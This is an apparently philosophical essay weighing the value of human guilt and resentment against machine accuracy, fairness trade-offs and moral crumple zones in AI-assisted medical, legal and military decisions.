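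It is just as hard to infer from weak reactions that nothing has been lost. Women rejected by the hiring algorithm lose the same jobs as women rejected by a sexist specialist. On Strawson's account, people may be right to resent the algorithm less, because its ratings don't express contempt. But anger also moves people to organise and demand changes. Bigman and colleagues warn that if algorithms provoke less anger, collective action against discrimination may weaken. Resenting the algorithm less would then harm women, even if it is justified.

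Some researchers propose using public blame of AI to help diagnose problems. They accept that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but think it is a mistake to dismiss the blame as scapegoating, because even misdirected blame can draw attention to harm where responsibility is spread thinly and institutions are avoiding it. If patients keep blaming a hospital's scheduling software, for example, somebody should find out who chose it and why nobody answers their complaints.

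Public anger is a good reason to investigate a system, but the experiments suggest that a lack of anger doesn't justify leaving it unexamined. People are often less angry at a biased algorithm than at a biased person, and they tend to excuse the machine when a person has made a mistake too. A rejected applicant also sees only her own rejection. In the story about the technology company, only an external audit revealed that the algorithm marked women down.

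## What the preference costs in accuracy, fairness and burden

The human doctor and the machine in Semler's example decide equally well, so a patient who prefers the human gives up nothing. Real doctors and machines are seldom equally accurate. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, a hospital that insists on human doctors accepts more mistakes in order to have doctors who can feel remorse.

### Ten extra deaths

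Suppose a hospital faces 1,000 decisions, and the patient dies if the decision is wrong. Human doctors would get 30 wrong and an artificial doctor 20. Assume for now that the human doctors feel guilty about every mistake and the artificial doctor about none.

Let *g* be how bad it is that nobody feels guilty about a death, as a fraction of how bad the death itself is. The human doctors' mistakes are then as bad as 30 deaths, and the artificial doctor's are as bad as 20 deaths plus 20 × *g* for the missing guilt. These are equal when *g* is one half, so the human doctors are the better choice only if two deaths without guilt are worse than three deaths with it.

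If humans make *h* mistakes and the machine makes *m*, the break-even value of *g* is (*h* − *m*) / *m*.

| Machine's mistakes (the humans make 30) | How bad the missing guilt must be, compared with the death |
|---|---|
| 29 | 3% as bad |
| 25 | 20% as bad |
| 20 | 50% as bad |
| 15 | Equally bad |
| 10 | Twice as bad |

Someone who cares about guilt could reasonably choose humans if they make one more mistake than the machine, but hardly if they make fifteen more. Only the ratio of mistakes matters, so the answer is the same if humans make three mistakes in a million decisions and the machine makes two. The machine's lack of guilt matters only when something goes wrong, and safer medicine makes that rarer along with the extra mistakes humans make.

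The result depends heavily on how reliably people feel guilty. If the human doctors feel guilty about only 20 of their 30 mistakes, the missing guilt has to be as bad as death before they are the better choice. If they feel guilty about only ten, each option leaves 20 deaths without guilt, but ten more people die under the human doctors.

The case for a human commander is stronger if the commander should also feel the weight of deaths that follow from correct decisions. Suppose that, besides the mistakes, 100 of the 1,000 decisions are right but still lead to a soldier's death. An artificial commander would then leave 120 deaths unfelt, and the break-even value would fall to one twelfth. Some soldiers might accept a human commander on those terms.

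Adding deaths and feelings together like this ignores who is harmed and who benefits. Ten patients who would have lived die so that other patients' families can have a doctor who is sorry. A patient may accept an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of death for herself because she wants a human doctor, but a hospital would find it much harder to justify imposing that risk on everyone.

In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, 28% of people still chose the doctor when the computer failed only a fifth as often as the doctor did. If their only reason was that a doctor would feel guilty about a failed operation, they would have to think the absence of that guilt was four times as bad as the failure itself. They more likely doubted the figures or wanted something else from the doctor.

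### Diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

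If every wrong diagnosis called for guilt, the absence of guilt when an AI errs would have to be nearly three times as bad as the wrong diagnosis itself to justify choosing the physician in the hardest cases. But a generalist who fails to recognise a disease she has never seen has usually done nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty. Her capacity for guilt therefore gives a patient even less reason to choose her.

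No patients took part in the study. A separate AI program answered MAI-DxO's questions from the case records, so the system never had to question people who might hesitate, misremember or hide their drinking. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the system, notes that none of the journal's cases involved a healthy person, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. They also left out the pain and risk of each test and the wait for its result. The emergency cases in the later study are more ordinary, but those patients were all ill enough for a hospital to admit them.

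The physicians also worked alone and outside any speciality. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard. So the gap between MAI-DxO and a good hospital is probably smaller than the scores suggest. Microsoft plans to test the system's reasoning with consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their usual treatment.

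Semler's doctor also does more than diagnose. The study didn't test decisions about how hard to press a frightened patient to have an operation, or when to stop treating a dying one. The scores are a good reason to use such a system for diagnosis, but they provide little evidence about who should decide what to do next.

### Who suffers the mistakes

The totals in the hospital example also don't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority that the artificial doctor's training data barely covered, and that 15 of its 20 mistakes kill people in that group. If the human doctors' mistakes are spread evenly across patients, they kill only about three people in the group. A patient from the minority is then five times as likely to die from a mistake with the artificial doctor, even though it is more accurate overall. She therefore has an excellent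 reason, unrelated to guilt, to want a human doctor.

But it may be impossible to treat every group fairly by every standard. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American states used to predict which defendants would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that several reasonable standards of fairness can't all be met at once.

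For example, suppose the police later rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group are later rearrested. This seems fair by that measure, but the program has wrongly labelled 20 of the 50 people in the first group who were not rearrested (40%), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10%).

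Human judges face the same conflict, and caring about every defendant doesn't remove it. They usually settle it without noticing, but a programmer may have to write the compromise down, which lets other people object to it. Insisting on a human judge can therefore make unfairness harder to find.

### The case against anger

Some philosophers think people would be better off with much less resentment, and so with less need for someone to direct it at. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer in return, although this suffering can't restore what the victim lost. She would keep only the part of anger expressed by "this is outrageous, and it must not happen again", because it is directed at prevention.

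Derk Pereboom has a different objection. As Altehenger and Menges note, he thinks luck and determinism undermine the kind of agency that would make people deserve blame. On this view, victims can protest without resentment, and wrongdoers can be sorry without deserving to suffer.

There is evidence that anger distorts judgment. In a 1998 experiment, Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock made some participants angry with a film of a bully beating up a teenager. Those participants then judged people in unrelated negligence cases more punitively. The film had less influence on participants who expected to have to justify their answers, although they were just as angry. Danaher adds that people eager to hold someone responsible may blame too quickly and overlook mitigating circumstances.

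This is a stronger objection to jurors' anger than to doctors' guilt, since a doctor feels guilty only after deciding. But the prospect of guilt can affect her decision. She may order a painful test the patient doesn't need because she dreads missing something, a motive an artificial doctor wouldn't have.

Defenders of resentment reply that it expresses self-respect. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argued that someone who never resents being wronged may not take her own rights seriously. If a doctor ignores a woman's pain for months because he finds her tiresome, her resentment shows that she thinks she deserved better. Nussbaum could answer that the woman can insist on this without wanting him to suffer. Still, asking her to feel no hostility towards him seems too much.

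Even if Murphy is right, his argument justifies only the patient's feelings, not the doctor's. The woman could stand up for herself just as firmly against an artificial doctor that dismissed her pain. She would want it to understand her complaint and change its behaviour, but her self-respect doesn't depend on whether it feels bad.

### Sparing people a tragic choice

Guilt and regret are also hard on the people who feel them. Danaher argues that this is sometimes a good reason to let a machine decide. The argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which someone has two obligations and can't meet both, but neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor may be able to save her 80-year-old patient or her 50-year-old one, but not both.

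Danaher uses a comparison from Bernard Williams to explain why such choices are painful even when people choose well. Moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs, because the losing obligation doesn't disappear. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops the belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York may go to Aruba and still wish he could have seen New York. A critic might object that the doctor's only real duty was to save the patient with more years to live, but Danaher replies that few people are certain enough of such rules to stop wondering whether they chose correctly.

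People facing a tragic choice can pretend it isn't tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or hand it to someone else. Handing it over usually moves the burden to that person. Facebook, for example, pays moderators to look at the worst material on the site so that its users don't have to, and the work can be traumatic. A machine that feels nothing could make a tragic choice without anyone suffering in this way. Danaher thinks we would then have to accept that sometimes neither the machine nor anyone else is responsible for the outcome.

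This conflicts with the argument for a human commander. Eleanor wants the commander to feel the weight of sending her into danger, whereas Danaher wants to relieve him of it. It should matter how often someone has to make such decisions. A commander can perhaps bear one in a career, but a doctor rationing ventilators in an epidemic may face one every night. Each family may value her distress as much as the last one did, while the harm to her builds up.

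The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even if the choice leaves something to regret. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field aren't answerable for where she draws the line. Danaher's answer seems right if the managers chose a good system and left it to weigh the claims, but it is much less convincing if they told the system to favour the cheapest patients.

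Managers could also abuse the argument. A hospital that saved money by buying too few ventilators would want to call the resulting choices tragic. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and warns that people who hand over too many hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

Programming a machine may also force people to spell out how much each person's life counts, which could make the burden heavier. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh lives. That would protect people's peace of mind, but the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator would lose a lot, because they would have no explanation and nobody who was sorry.

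Semler's artificial doctor would offer a better trade-off, because it could be responsible for the choice without suffering over it. It could explain its decision to the family, and no human doctor would have to lie awake over having made it.

### The moral crumple zone

A human who stays in the process may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine she barely controls, even if nobody intends this. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

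In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. The police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The driver was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road, but other people had made her attention the last protection against a known kind of failure.

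Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two pilots who had mostly monitored automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

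Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Investigators spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when people want an answer quickly.

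### When a machine advises and a human decides

The obvious compromise is for the machine to recommend and the human to decide. To make a real choice, a doctor needs evidence besides the recommendation, enough time to consider it, and enough practice deciding alone to notice when something is wrong. The Air France pilots had too little practice for the emergency they faced. The doctor must also be free to disagree. If her hospital investigates all doctors who overrule the machine but never those who follow it, she will learn to follow it.

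A human decision-maker must also decide well. Suppose a hospital's doctors and a machine would both get the same five decisions wrong, and disagree about 40 others, of which the machine is right about 25 and the doctors about 15. Doctors who always follow the machine make its 20 mistakes. If they reconsider each disagreement and reach the right answer in 30 of the 40 cases, they make only 15 mistakes, fewer than either would alone. But if they do no better than tossing a coin, they make 25, and five more patients die than if they had always followed the machine.

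In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Danaher cites research on *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine to save effort. So the compromise may reduce accuracy when people overrule a better machine, and when they defer to it, they may not really be making the decision.

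If the doctor overruled a sound recommendation because she was in a hurry, the resulting death is her fault, and guilt is appropriate. If she followed a recommendation she had good reason to trust and no way to check, guilt is not appropriate, and the hospital shouldn't let the family think she chose freely.

It might be better for the machine and the doctor to answer different questions. The machine could work out what is wrong with the patient and how likely each treatment is to succeed. The doctor could then help the patient decide whether a small chance of recovery is worth three months in hospital. If she pressed him into an operation he didn't want, that would be her decision, however accurate the machine's figures were.
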